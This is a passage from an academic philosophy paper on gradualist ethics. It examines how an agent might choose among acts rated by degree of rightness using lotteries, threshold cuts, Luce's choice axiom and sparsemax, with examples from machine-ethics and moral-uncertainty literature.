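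The defender could lower the rating to 0 by saying that ten thousand deaths cancel the reason to save one person. But this would give the opposing consideration, or the theory behind it, a veto, and proponents of other theories could demand the same. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a collapsed person will die unless the robot controls the flames. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot's designers have given it 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2 because the expected number of lives saved is two on the left and one on the right. The other 1 per cent is in a theory of duty, which gives priority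 to the person in plain danger and scores the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000.

If the robot weights the scores by credence and adds them up, the left room gets −100.99 and the right room −11.98. The theory with 1 per cent of the credence determines the choice, which Szabo and colleagues call fanaticism. A veto would be worse, because the theory of duty counts both choices as impermissible, and if it could set ratings to 0, the robot would have no act left. With other sets of options, a theory with an unlimited veto could exclude every act except the one it rates highest, which amounts to the dictatorship that Peterson's argument from Arrow's theorem was meant to avoid.

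Szabo and colleagues would replace the weighted average with a weighted median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. Because the utilitarian theory has 99 per cent of the credence, it supplies the median, and the robot goes left. With a median, a theory with little credence can't determine the choice by itself, so it also can't rule out an atrocity that theories with most of the credence permit.

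*Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milder veto. Over three rounds of runoffs, the agent draws theories at random, with chances that depend on her credences, and the theories she draws eliminate options. If a theory would eliminate every remaining option, she draws again. In one of the post's examples, two theories count an option as impermissible, but a third gives it 10, that theory's top score. If she draws the third theory, the option stays in. This veto makes a terrible act less likely, but it cannot support the claim that the act's probability is exactly zero.

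The defender could also reach zero by counting an act with so little in its favour as entirely wrong, but this moves the cut into the rating. Rounding 0.001 down to 0 before the lottery leads to the same choices as keeping the rating and dropping every act below 0.01, and she still has to say where the rounding stops. She is arguably worse off than someone who admits to making a cut. A person who rates opening the dam at 0.001 and then refuses to do it has at least reached a verdict that reflects the trapped person's claim. Rounding removes that claim from the verdict too, and Peterson argued for degrees of rightness on the grounds that verdicts should reflect such considerations.

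### Low ratings and grave harm

A cut would stop the agent from opening the dam, but only because the most harmful act in that case also has the lowest rating. Often the most harmful act is not the one with the lowest rating. Peterson discusses Tom Dougherty's example of a noisy party, which is clearly not wrong at eight in the evening, clearly wrong at three in the morning, and somewhere in between at midnight. At half past two, carrying on with the party might be right to degree 0.05. In another case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A gradualist might rate diverting it at 0.55 and doing nothing at 0.45. A cut at 0.10 would rule out continuing the party, which would deprive the neighbours of some sleep, but would allow both options in the trolley case, where at least one person dies either way.

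In the trolley case someone dies whatever happens, so perhaps no rule could do better. The result is harder to excuse in a medical case. Suppose a doctor's probabilities are 0.70 for giving a standard treatment, 0.25 for performing an operation that might cure the patient completely but could also kill her, and 0.05 for putting off the decision with a comforting half-truth. Dropping every act below 0.10 removes the half-truth, and rescaling raises the chance of the operation from 25 per cent to just over 26. The increase is small, but it defeats the purpose of the cut, which was to make the patient safer, so a rule meant to limit harm should refer to harm.

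### Mistaken ratings

A better argument for a cut by rating is that ratings are only estimates. An agent might, for example, face the five-act menu with a sixth act, F, which is entirely wrong but which she mistakenly rates at 0.05. She would then choose F with probability 0.05/2.05, or about 2.4 per cent, when that probability should be zero. Over twenty choices, the probability that she performs F at least once is about 39 per cent.

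An agent can misrate an entirely wrong act only by rating it too high, because no rating can be lower than 0. Under full support, even the smallest overestimate puts the act into the lottery. Most situations offer many entirely wrong acts, and if the agent misrated ten of them at 0.05, those acts would together receive a fifth of the probability. This weakens the reply that terrible acts already have probability zero, because the reply depends on the agent being able to tell a rating of 0 from one slightly above it.

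If the agent knows that her ratings are rarely off by more than 0.05, she can drop every act rated 0.05 or lower and be fairly confident that nothing entirely wrong remains. She will lose some acts that really are slightly right, but each had only a small chance of being chosen. The argument requires only the premise that doing something entirely wrong is a worse mistake than passing over something slightly right, not that slightly right acts deserve exclusion. The threshold should roughly match the size of the likely errors, so an agent with perfect ratings would not need one.

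The maximising rule is safer still against small errors, because F would need a rating above 0.80 to displace A. The lottery does better against large errors. If the agent mistakenly rated F at 0.85, she would choose it every time under the maximising rule and about 30 per cent of the time under the proportional rule. Dropping D and E would raise that figure to 33 per cent. A cut therefore protects the agent against acts that she slightly overrates, but makes her a little more likely to choose acts that she badly overrates.

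### Crowded menus

The last argument depends on how many acts the agent has to choose from. Suppose the agent can also choose from forty more acts, each rated 0.05. Their ratings add up to 2.00, the same total as the original five, so they take half the probability. The chance of A falls from 40 per cent to 20, and the average degree of rightness of what the agent does falls from 0.56 to 0.31. Each new act has a chance of only 1.25 per cent, which may look tolerable by itself, but the agent will now perform an act rated 0.15 or lower more often than not. With 360 new acts instead of forty, their share would be 90 per cent.

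Some of this may be an artifact of how acts are counted. One poor act becomes forty if each minute at which someone might do it is treated as a separate option. Ecoffet and Lehman describe the same problem for theories. Under one voting scheme, each theory receives a budget equal to its credence, and each vote uses up an amount equal to the square of its size. With 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology (the family of theories based on duties), diverting the trolley wins with 55 per cent of the vote. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20 per cent each, both of which still favour doing nothing, that option wins with 54 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and scaling the votes by credence afterwards.

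A gradualist could do something similar by grouping acts that rest on the same reasons and giving each group a single share. Forty extra copies of B, each rated 0.50, would take about 91 per cent of the draws. Grouping would solve this problem, but a cut by rating would not, because it could not remove the copies without also removing B.

Grouping does not help, though, when forty acts rest on forty different reasons. Suppose a relief worker can share her medicine among forty patients, which is right to degree 0.90, or give all of it to any one of them, which is right to degree 0.05. If each patient is a separate source of reasons, there is a case for giving each act of favouritism its own place in the lottery. Under full support, she then gives everything to a single patient 69 per cent of the time. This result is very hard to defend, even though no act is misrated or a copy of another.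 A cut just above 0.05 would have her share the medicine every time, as would the maximising rule.

Bad options can also distort a choice that involves no lottery. Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance voting, in which the agent rescales each theory's scores to a common spread, weights them by credence and picks the act with the highest total. They ran it on a simulated trolley problem, then added a "doomsday" act that neither theory would ever choose. In many situations, the agent then switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

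A single choice with ten people on the main track and one on the side track shows roughly how large the effect is. Utilitarianism scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −10, while deontology scores them at −1 and 0. With only these two acts, the agent diverts the trolley if her credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. Adding the doomsday act, which scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, raises this threshold to about 77 per cent. The act stretches the utilitarian scale much more than the deontological one, which shrinks the gap between the other two acts on the utilitarian scale. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the agent could remove the doomsday act before voting, because both theories rank it last, but they see no obvious way to extend this remedy to more complicated menus.

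## Formal analysis of fixed, relative and cumulative cuts

An agent who wants to remove poor options before drawing lots needs a rule for identifying them. The simplest rules use only the available options' degrees of rightness. Moral philosophers have hardly discussed these rules, though engineers use similar ones to select a language model's next word.

### Three cuts on one menu

Under each of these rules, the agent settles which acts stay and then applies the proportional rule to those acts alone. The rules differ only in how they determine K, the set of acts that stay:

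- Under a fixed threshold t, K contains every act with r(i) ≥ t.
- Under a relative cutoff f, K contains every act with r(i) ≥ f × r(best), where r(best) is the highest rating on the menu.
- Under a cumulative cutoff m, the agent goes through the acts from best to worst, adding up their full-support probabilities, and stops as soon as the total reaches m. K contains the acts she has counted by then.

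The table applies t = 0.2, f = 0.25 and m = 0.9 to the five-act menu.

| Act | Degree of rightness | Full support | Fixed threshold 0.2 | Relative cutoff 0.25 | Cumulative cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
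| Average degree of rightness | | 0.5625 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.587 |

The relative cutoff agrees with the fixed threshold here because a quarter of A's 0.80 is 0.20. The cumulative cutoff is more lenient, because A, B and C together have 0.875 of the probability, just short of 0.9, so the agent must include D as well.

Even the stricter cuts close only about a quarter of the gap between full support and the maximising rule's 0.80. Most of the shortfall comes from B and C, which the agent still draws more than half the time. Any cut that keeps B and C will therefore do little to satisfy someone who objects to the lottery mainly because of its low average.

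### When the menu changes

Suppose the agent can choose only among acts rated 0.18, 0.15 and 0.05. The fixed threshold excludes all three. She still has to do something (doing nothing, if possible, would be an act on the menu with its own rating), so a fixed threshold needs a fallback. She might keep all three acts, giving the best one a 47 per cent chance. But if its rating rose from 0.18 to 0.20, it would be the only act over the threshold and she would perform it every time. Or she might keep only the best act. She would then stop choosing randomly when every option is mostly wrong, which is odd for a gradualist, since reasons can conflict in such cases as much as in any other.

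A relative cutoff never empties a menu, because the best act always passes. On this menu the threshold falls to 0.045, all three acts stay, and the near-impermissible one is chosen with 13 per cent probability. The relative cutoff is therefore most lenient in absolute terms when every option is bad. That may be reasonable if the only reason to exclude an act is that the agent could do much better. But here the cutoff does not protect an agent who adopted it to avoid doing things that are almost entirely wrong.

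The relative cutoff also makes D's place in the lottery depend on A. If A becomes unavailable, B is the best remaining act, the cutoff drops from 0.20 to 0.125, and D returns with a chance of nearly 14 per cent, though it is no more right than before. People ordinarily find a poor act easier to excuse when the good one is out of reach, but B and C are still available, and both are at least three times as right as D.

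The cumulative cutoff does worst on crowded menus, where a cut seemed most useful. If forty acts rated 0.05 are added to the original five, the original five together have half the probability, and the agent needs thirty-two of the new acts to reach 0.9. She then performs one of the new acts 44 per cent of the time. She also has to choose which eight to leave out, although all forty are equally right. The same cut removed E from the five-act menu but now keeps it, only because forty worse acts have been added. The fixed threshold and the relative cutoff still keep only A, B and C.

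### Luce's choice axiom

Some of these shifts break a well-known consistency condition. In the 1950s the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that connects an agent's chances on different menus. Take a menu M and a smaller menu N that lies within it. Under the Choice Axiom, every act i in N satisfies

p(i from M) = p(i from N) × p(N from M)

where p(N from M) is the chance that an agent facing M picks something in N. She gets the same chances whether she draws from M directly or first draws the part of M she will choose from and then draws within it. The proportional rule with full support passes this test. On the five-act menu, the agent picks one of A, B and C with probability 0.875. Offered only those three, she picks A with probability 0.457. The product is 0.40, which is A's chance on the full menu. An equivalent way to put the axiom is that the odds of A against B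 may not depend on what else is available.

Luce combined the axiom with positivity, the assumption that in any choice between two acts, each has some chance of being chosen. Together they imply that every act has a fixed positive weight, and that its probability of being chosen from a menu is its weight divided by the total weight of the acts on that menu. The proportional rule is this model with degrees of rightness as the weights, at least for acts rated above zero.

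The requirement of full support comes from positivity, not from consistency. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) consider positivity too restrictive. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* proves that, without it, a random choice rule satisfies the Choice Axiom if and only if probabilities within the support are proportional to fixed weights and the support itself obeys the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard condition on non-random choice. Under this condition, if the menu shrinks and at least one act that had positive probability remains, the acts with positive probability on the smaller menu must be exactly those that had it before and are still available.

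The relative cutoff fails this condition. When A is removed, B and C stay in the support, but D joins them. In terms of the original axiom, D's chance on the full menu is zero, while the product on the right-hand side is 0.136 × 0.543, or about 0.074. The cumulative cutoff fails too. E has no chance on the five-act menu, but when it is removed, A, B and C have 0.921 of the remaining probability, so the agent stops before she reaches D, and D drops out of the support.

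A fixed threshold satisfies the Weak Axiom if the agent has a suitable fallback for menus where no act reaches the threshold, such as keeping every act or keeping only the best. (A relative cutoff as the fallback would violate the axiom on those menus.) The theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explains why. A support that obeys the Weak Axiom always consists of the acts that come first in some ranking with ties. With the keep-everything fallback, all acts rated 0.2 or higher tie for first, and all lower acts tie for second. An agent could add a second threshold at 0.5 without violating the axiom. She would then draw only between A and B on the five-act menu, with chances of 0.615 and 0.385, and would turn to acts rated between 0.2 and 0.5 only when no act reached 0.5.

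So a cut that respects Luce's axiom sorts acts into classes, and the agent chooses by lottery within the highest available class. This result partly supports Bader's suspicion that gradualism would collapse into a binary view once agents had to act on it. The classes determine which acts an agent may perform, and the degrees affect only the odds within a class.

Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality", but it isn't obviously a requirement of morality. Someone who holds that the presence of a much better act counts against a poor one will not mind that the relative cutoff violates the axiom. That defence doesn't work for the cumulative cutoff, which drops D from the support when a worse act is removed.

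### Models that allow zero probabilities

*General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) keeps Luce's fixed odds but relaxes his restrictions on the support. It starts with a drinker who sometimes chooses beer over wine and sometimes soda over beer, but never soda when wine is available. Luce's formula can give soda a zero chance against wine only if soda has zero weight, and then she would never choose it over beer either. The general Luce model gives every act a positive weight but lets each menu's support be any non-empty part of that menu, so it covers all three cuts.

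In Echenique and Saito's two-stage model, some options dominate others, and the agent draws among the undominated ones. A fixed threshold with the keep-everything fallback fits this model because every act above the threshold dominates every act below it. In their threshold model, x dominates y when x's weight is more than (1 + α) times y's, for some fixed α ≥ 0. Setting α = 3 gives the relative cutoff of 0.25. A then dominates D, but there is no dominance between A and B or between B and D, so A, B and D follow the same pattern as wine, beer and soda.

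The relative cutoff therefore breaks Luce's axiom in an orderly way. It satisfies three weaker axioms that Echenique and Saito use for the two-stage model, and the cumulative cutoff violates all of them:

- Weak Regularity: an act with no chance against a single rival has no chance on any menu that includes that rival. Under the cumulative cutoff, an act rated 0.05 has no chance against A alone, because A has 94 per cent of the probability. It can gain one when thirty-nine others like it are present.
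- Independence of Dominated Alternatives: removing an act that has no chance leaves all the other chances as they were. Removing E, however, takes away D's 8 per cent.
- Probabilistic β: an act with some chance against each rival separately has some chance against all of them together. E has a chance against any one of the other four acts (11 per cent against A), but none against all four.

An agent may also care about regularity, the condition that adding an act to a menu never raises the chance of another act already on it. The relative cutoff can violate this condition, which full support always satisfies. Suppose the menu contains B and ten worse acts, each rated 0.15. The cutoff is 0.125, so every act stays and B has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. Adding A, which is better than B, raises the cutoff to 0.20. This excludes the ten worse acts and increases B's chance to 38 per cent.

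This violation seems harmless, since the ten poor acts are the ones that lose. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, distinguish harmless violations of regularity from harmful ones, which they call "choice overload". They study choosers who keep every option close enough to the best, where "close enough" can vary with the menu. In their model, overload occurs if and only if the chooser would keep some option on a larger menu but reject it on a smaller one. The relative cutoff never produces this pattern, because removing acts never raises the threshold. The cumulative cutoff does, since it drops E from the menu of five acts but keeps it when the menu grows to forty-five. To fit Caliari and Petri's model, the agent must also keep or drop equally rated acts together. She then has to keep all forty added acts, which restores full support.

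### What counts as one act

Any cut also depends on how the agent divides her possible conduct into acts. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) examines a similar problem in rules that ignore improbable states. Two military commanders have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not fire. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, which hold 99 and 101 civilians. The overall probability of hitting each building is 0.002, so she may ignore both possibilities and fire. Comparing each state's probability with that of the most probable state doesn't solve the problem, because splitting the safe outcome into two equally likely ones doubles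 the relative probability of a malfunction.

The problem carries over to acts only in part. Dividing a state in two also divides its probability, but degrees of rightness don't divide this way. If the agent can do D with either hand, each version is still right to degree 0.15. Splitting an act into equally right versions therefore cannot move it across a fixed threshold or a relative cutoff, although it does give the act more shares in the lottery if it survives the cut.

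The cumulative cutoff, by contrast, adds up probabilities, so even pointless splitting affects it. If the agent describes A as two acts, each rated 0.80, both versions of A together with B and C have 0.911 of the probability, and D drops out. If she describes E as three acts, one enters the lottery while the other two, which are equally right, stay out.

The fixed and relative cuts cause problems when versions of an act differ in rightness. Suppose an agent who has been drinking could visit a sick friend. She rates the visit at 0.30, but going by taxi would be right to degree 0.45 and driving herself to degree 0.10. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the visit stays in the lottery, and she may end up driving. If she lists the two ways of travelling separately, the cut removes driving, so the finer list is clearly better here. A sensible policy is to divide acts until their versions no longer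 differ in the reasons for and against them, and then to stop. This would be hard to follow, but it at least rules out counting the two hands separately.

One could adjust the threshold to the description, but Barrington argues that movable thresholds for ignoring improbable states lead to preference reversals. In his example, a clinician can inject a patient with an ordinary vaccine, which has a one in 100 million chance of being deadly, or a pink one that is a hundred times riskier. If she places the threshold between the two risks, she prefers the ordinary vaccine to none. Then a blue vaccine becomes available that is ten times safer than the ordinary one. She lowers the threshold to favour it, and now prefers no vaccine to the ordinary one. The relative cutoff also moves with the menu, but its effects are milder. Adding A can reduce D's probability to zero, but it can never make a less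 right act more likely than a more right one. Barrington suggests filtering out acts that are too likely to violate a duty, rather than improbable states, and then choosing the best remaining act.

### The jump at the line

Suppose D's rating is uncertain and the agent revises it upwards without changing the other ratings. Under the fixed threshold, D has no chance of being chosen at a rating of 0.199 and a 10.3 per cent chance at 0.200. Raising the rating from 0.19 to 0.21 adds 10.7 percentage points to D's chance, about thirteen times as much as raising it from 0.30 to 0.32.

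Under the relative and cumulative cutoffs, D's chance can jump even if its own rating stays at 0.15. Under the relative cutoff, lowering A's rating from 0.61 to 0.60 gives D a chance of almost 9 per cent. Under the cumulative cutoff, D loses its 8 per cent chance if E's rating falls from 0.05 to 0.04, although E has no chance either way. People probably can't judge differences of 0.01, if they can rate acts on such a scale at all.

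These jumps are open to the objection that any line is arbitrary. Alastair Norcross, who defends a form of consequentialism that ranks acts only as better or worse, has made this objection to lines between right and wrong. Mason (2025), in *Degrees and Demands*, finds it compelling. If only the best act is right, a very slightly worse act is wrong, and if an act merely has to be good enough, some act passes while another, barely worse, fails. Norcross illustrates the point with two people who ought to give a tenth of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones between 11 and 12. Norcross thinks any reason to persuade Smith to give the extra 1 per cent is equally a reason to persuade Jones, even though only Smith would cross the line by giving it.

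Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, changes the example so that Jones ought to give 15 per cent, because a maximising consequentialist would never have set his duty at 10 per cent if giving 12 did more good. He agrees that a bystander has no more reason to persuade Smith than to persuade Jones. But he thinks the threshold still matters to Smith, because Smith avoids a moral mistake only by reaching it. Kagan denies that disagreement about which acts are mistakes makes every answer arbitrary. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, had also argued that Norcross could not justify his claim that the choice of a threshold will always be arbitrary.

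Kagan's defence works less well for a cut at 0.2. It relies on a difference between acts that are mistakes and acts that aren't, whereas acts rated 0.19 and 0.21 are both slightly right and mostly wrong. A gradualist can point to real differences at 0 and 1, where one side of the conflict disappears, and perhaps at one half, where an act stops being more wrong than right. Peterson's threshold criterion draws its line at one half, which is easier to defend than 0.2 or 0.3, though it would exclude C, which is nearly as right as B.

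Gradualists also cannot easily dismiss the objection. Crisp defended the standard view of rightness against the charge that it implies "deontic leaps", sudden changes in the verdict where the underlying considerations hardly differ. A gradualist who makes that charge and then adopts a cut moves the leap from the verdict to the lottery without removing it.

Her best answer is probably that a cut needs to serve a purpose, not mark a moral boundary. If she wants to exclude entirely wrong acts that she may have overrated, the likely size of her errors gives her a range of suitable thresholds, and she can pick any value in it, much as a town picks a speed limit. This justifies having a line somewhere in the range, but it doesn't remove the jump. She has to accept that some act just below the line deserved almost the same treatment as one just above it.

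Mason suggests a different way to do without sharp lines. She keeps the idea that morality makes demands, but allows them to vary in strength. A parent who tells a child "you must do your homework" means it, though less strongly than "you must not accept friend requests from strangers". An agent could similarly let the probability of choosing an act shrink gradually to zero as the act's rating falls.

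### Sparsemax, a cut without a jump

Machine learning has a rule that works in this way. Programs often have to turn a list of scores into probabilities, and the usual function for this, softmax, gives every item some probability. People who want exact zeros commonly cut off the small probabilities at a threshold. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, propose a function that produces zeros by itself. Sparsemax returns the set of probabilities that lies closest to the scores in ordinary geometric distance. If the scores are degrees of rightness, this amounts to subtracting the same number τ from each of them and replacing any negative result with zero:

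p(i) = max(0, r(i) − τ)

The agent sets τ so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. She first ranks the acts from highest to lowest rating, where r(k) is the rating of the act in position k. That act stays if 1 + k × r(k) is greater than the sum of the k highest ratings. To get τ, she adds up the ratings of the acts that stay, subtracts one, and divides by the number of those acts.

On the five-act menu, C stays because 1 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.35, which is more than 1.75. D drops out because 1 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.60, which is less than 1.90. So τ = (1.75 − 1)/3 = 0.25, and A, B and C have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The average degree of rightness is 0.655, higher than under any of the cuts in the table.

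If D's rating rose past 0.25, D would enter the lottery, and its chance would increase continuously from zero. At a rating of 0.26, its chance would still be under 1 per cent. Sparsemax also satisfies regularity, because adding an act never lowers τ.

Sparsemax preserves differences between ratings, not their ratios. A's rating is 0.30 higher than B's, and its probability is also 0.30 higher, but A is 1.6 times as right as B and 2.2 times as likely. Martins and Astudillo prove that the gap between two probabilities is never larger than the gap between the scores. Since Peterson asks only that an act's probability "reflect" its degree of rightness, a gradualist could accept this as one way of meeting his criterion. But she would have to give up Luce's fixed odds, and with them even the general Luce model. If A disappears, τ falls to 0.05, D and E return with chances of 10 and 5 per cent, and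 the odds of B against C change from 1.25 to about 1.13.

Sparsemax gives the worst acts too much probability when the ratings add up to less than one. For acts rated 0.18, 0.15 and 0.05, τ is about −0.21, so the agent adds about 0.21 to each rating instead of subtracting from it. The worst act then has a 26 per cent chance, about twice its chance under full support. If the menu also contained an entirely wrong act, the agent would choose it with a probability of more than 15 per cent, which no gradualist could accept. The agent can avoid this by using sparsemax only when the ratings add up to more than one and the ordinary proportional rule otherwise. The two rules agree when the total is exactly one, so switching between them creates no new jump. But she then has no cut on menus with a total below one, which include every menu of a few very poor acts.

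### What the ratings have to mean

Sparsemax has no explicit threshold, fraction or total, but its result depends on the unit of measurement. If the agent halved every rating on the five-act menu, the ratings would add up to one and sparsemax would give all five acts their full-support probabilities. If she multiplied every rating by three and a third, only A would remain in the support. Martins and Astudillo treat this rescaling as an adjustable "temperature". A gradualist, however, needs a reason to count an entirely right act as 1 rather than 2 or 1/2, because that choice is as open to the charge of arbitrariness as a threshold is.

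The other cuts depend on the scale in different ways. Halving every rating does not affect the relative and cumulative cutoffs, because they use only ratios. Adding 0.10 to every rating does not affect sparsemax, but it lets D pass the relative cutoff. A fixed threshold is sensitive to both kinds of change. With the threshold at 0.2, adding 0.10 would bring all five acts up to or above it, and multiplying every rating by 0.4 would push C below it.

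An agent's choice probabilities can reveal the ratios between the weights. Echenique and Saito show that the probabilities in their model fix the weights up to multiplication by a positive number, as long as a chain of comparable options connects any two that never appear in the same lottery. Under the relative cutoff, A and D never appear together, but the odds of A against B are 1.6, and the odds of B against D are 3.33 when those two are the only options. Multiplying these odds shows that A's weight is 5.33 times D's. Because the probabilities fix only such ratios, they don't determine whether D is right to degree 0.15 or 0.015.

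That level has to come from the meaning of "entirely right" and "entirely wrong". If Campbell Brown's objection to Lockhart applies to degrees of rightness generally, they cannot be compared across situations, and an agent cannot use a fixed threshold. She can still use a relative cutoff, because it compares only acts on the same menu.

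## Formal analysis of cuts that depend on context

Fixed, relative and cumulative cuts use nothing but ratings. A context-dependent exclusion uses other facts as well, such as how much harm an act could do. The agent keeps act i if and only if

r(i) ≥ t(i)

and works out the threshold t(i) afresh for each act in each choice. No published work seems to propose such a rule for partly right acts, so the formulas and most of the numbers that follow are illustrations. The difficulties are better documented, because philosophers and computer scientists have studied similar rules for dividing medical resources and for programming machines.

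### When a clearly better act is available

The relative cutoff readmits D when A becomes unavailable, even though B and C are still available. The agent could instead use an absolute standard, dropping every act rated below t if the menu contains an act rated at least s, and keeping every act otherwise. With t = 0.2 and s = 0.5, she drops D and E from the five-act menu, and they stay out when A becomes unavailable because B is rated at least s.

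The problem recurs if B becomes unavailable too. The best remaining act is then C, which at 0.45 falls just short of the standard, so D and E return with chances of 21 and 14 per cent. C was in the lottery when D and E were excluded, and now all three are in it, which violates the Weak Axiom. Such violations can be avoided only by setting s equal to t, which gives the fixed threshold with the keep-everything fallback. An agent who wants to respect Luce's axiom can therefore let exclusion depend on whether an acceptable act is available, but not on whether a clearly better one is.

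*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a machine ethics program with this consistent structure. The program checks candidate acts against a list of ethical properties, each with a priority, such as protection of life (100), truthfulness (50) and privacy (40). It compares two acts at the highest priority where one violates more properties than the other, and prefers the act with fewer violations there. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program prefers lying, because the truth would endanger a life and the lie violates only truthfulness. The designers can also mark properties as hard. The program then rejects any act that violates a hard property if some alternative violates none. If every act violates a hard property, the program reports that no act is admissible and compares them by priority.

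Drechsler and Plump want the best act, not a lottery, but a gradualist could borrow their hard properties and draw lots among the acts that pass. This would sort acts by kind rather than by rating, which suits the worry about irreversible disasters, but it would also make the rule rigid. In the sample list, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life is not, so the program would reject a discriminatory act even if the only alternative endangered somebody's life. Drechsler and Plump offer the list as an illustration, not as the correct ethics, but any list of hard properties can produce such a case, because the program checks only that an alternative violates no hard property, not that it is better overall.

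### When a strong claim silences a weak one

Philosophers have studied this kind of exclusion most in cases where people compete for help. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, a version of what philosophers now call the relevance view. Mann (2026) describes the view as a middle ground between aggregation and non-aggregation.

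On this principle, everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it. The agent then satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. A large enough number of people facing paraplegia can therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, most of them philosophers or philosophy students, 64 per cent gave both answers.

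Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) defines "strong enough" through the case of a person who must choose between his own claim and a stranger's, and who may favour himself as far as morality allows. He may save himself from paraplegia instead of saving the stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is irrelevant because he may not let the stranger die to avoid one.

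A gradualist who used this test in place of an arbitrary fraction, such as a quarter, would not remove the right acts. When the agent must decide whether to open the dam, the trapped person is permitted to put his own life ahead of any single townsperson's. His claim is therefore relevant, and opening the dam stays in the lottery. Under Voorhoeve's own principle, the agent never opens the dam, because he always satisfies the greatest total of claims and ten thousand lives outweigh one. The test removes near-impermissible acts that have only trivial claims behind them, but it keeps those that have a serious claim behind them and overwhelming numbers against them.

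The relevance view's verdicts also depend on which options are available, and Norcross, Parfit and Halstead have each raised this as an objection. Suppose a severed finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If an agent can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, then on this view she should save the fingers. If she has a third option of saving one person from death, the fingers become irrelevant and she should prevent the paraplegia. She therefore has to find out whether she could save the dying person, although she will not save him in either case.

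Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works the same way. You may keep your spare room empty instead of taking in an asylum seeker, because hosting one goes beyond your duty. If a friend whom you once promised to host now asks to stay, you may not refuse him just to protect your privacy, but you may refuse him in order to host the asylum seeker. The promise rules out keeping the room empty, even if you host the asylum seeker and never keep the promise, and you have reason to check whether your friend has written.

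The objection is weaker against a lottery than against the relevance view, because an agent who applies the relative cutoff to the five-act menu performs A almost half the time and so needs to know whether A is available. It is still odd that A's presence excludes D even when the draw selects B. Voorhoeve's reply helps explain this, because somebody who would have benefited from A could reasonably resent losing out to D but not to B. If A is better for a reason that gives nobody a claim, the agent needs a different explanation.

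### How grave and how reversible the harm is

A threshold that rises with the harm an act risks could take the form

t(i) = c × g(i) × (1 − v(i))

where g(i) is the gravity of the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, v(i) is the share of it that somebody could later undo, and c is the rating that the agent demands of an act with the gravest and most permanent consequences. In the doctor's case, suppose that the standard treatment is rated 0.70, the operation 0.25 and the half-truth 0.05. With c = 0.5, an operation with a gravity of 0.8 and no prospect of reversal needs a rating of 0.40, so she drops it. The half-truth, with a gravity of 0.1 of which half is reversible, needs only 0.025, and it stays with a chance of about 7 per cent. A fixed threshold of 0.10 did the opposite. The formula also removes opening the dam and lets the late party continue.

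An agent can consistently count harm twice, once in weighing the reasons for and against an act and again in deciding how much imbalance she will tolerate. Harm has already lowered the act's rating, but the rating reflects only the balance of reasons and doesn't determine how much imbalance is tolerable.

A more serious problem is that the measure of harm can favor one side of the conflict that the lottery was supposed to respect. If an agent in the trolley case measures gravity by the number of deaths, she will require a higher rating for doing nothing, which leaves five people dead. If she measures it by the number of people she kills, she will require a higher rating for diverting the trolley. With either measure, she could end up using one moral theory to exclude the other theory's act before the draw. The danger is smaller when all the theories agree about which outcomes are disastrous,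 as they presumably do about drowning a town.

Most dangerous acts only risk harm, so g(i) has to allow for probability. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes a way to do this for AI systems that obey absolute duties. The system calculates each act's expected amount of duty violation, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and uses ordinary expected value to choose among the acts with the lowest rounded amount. If the unit is a tenth of a killing, a 4 per cent chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the system may take that risk for the sake of a benefit. The same chance of killing a thousand people amounts to 40 expected killings, which does not round to zero. A rule that ignored probabilities of 4 per cent would treat the two risks alike.

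Rounding can require an act that would not be required if the agent knew the facts, whatever they were. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will cause many other deaths. If any other chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. A 1 per cent risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so Ronnie ought to pull. Yet if he knew that the chamber was loaded, he would have a duty not to pull, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. Barrington accepts this odd result because the uncertainty removes the prohibition while preserving the possible benefit. The same would happen under a cut that excluded acts by expected harm, and the agent could then have a motive not to look in the chamber.

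### How often the choice recurs

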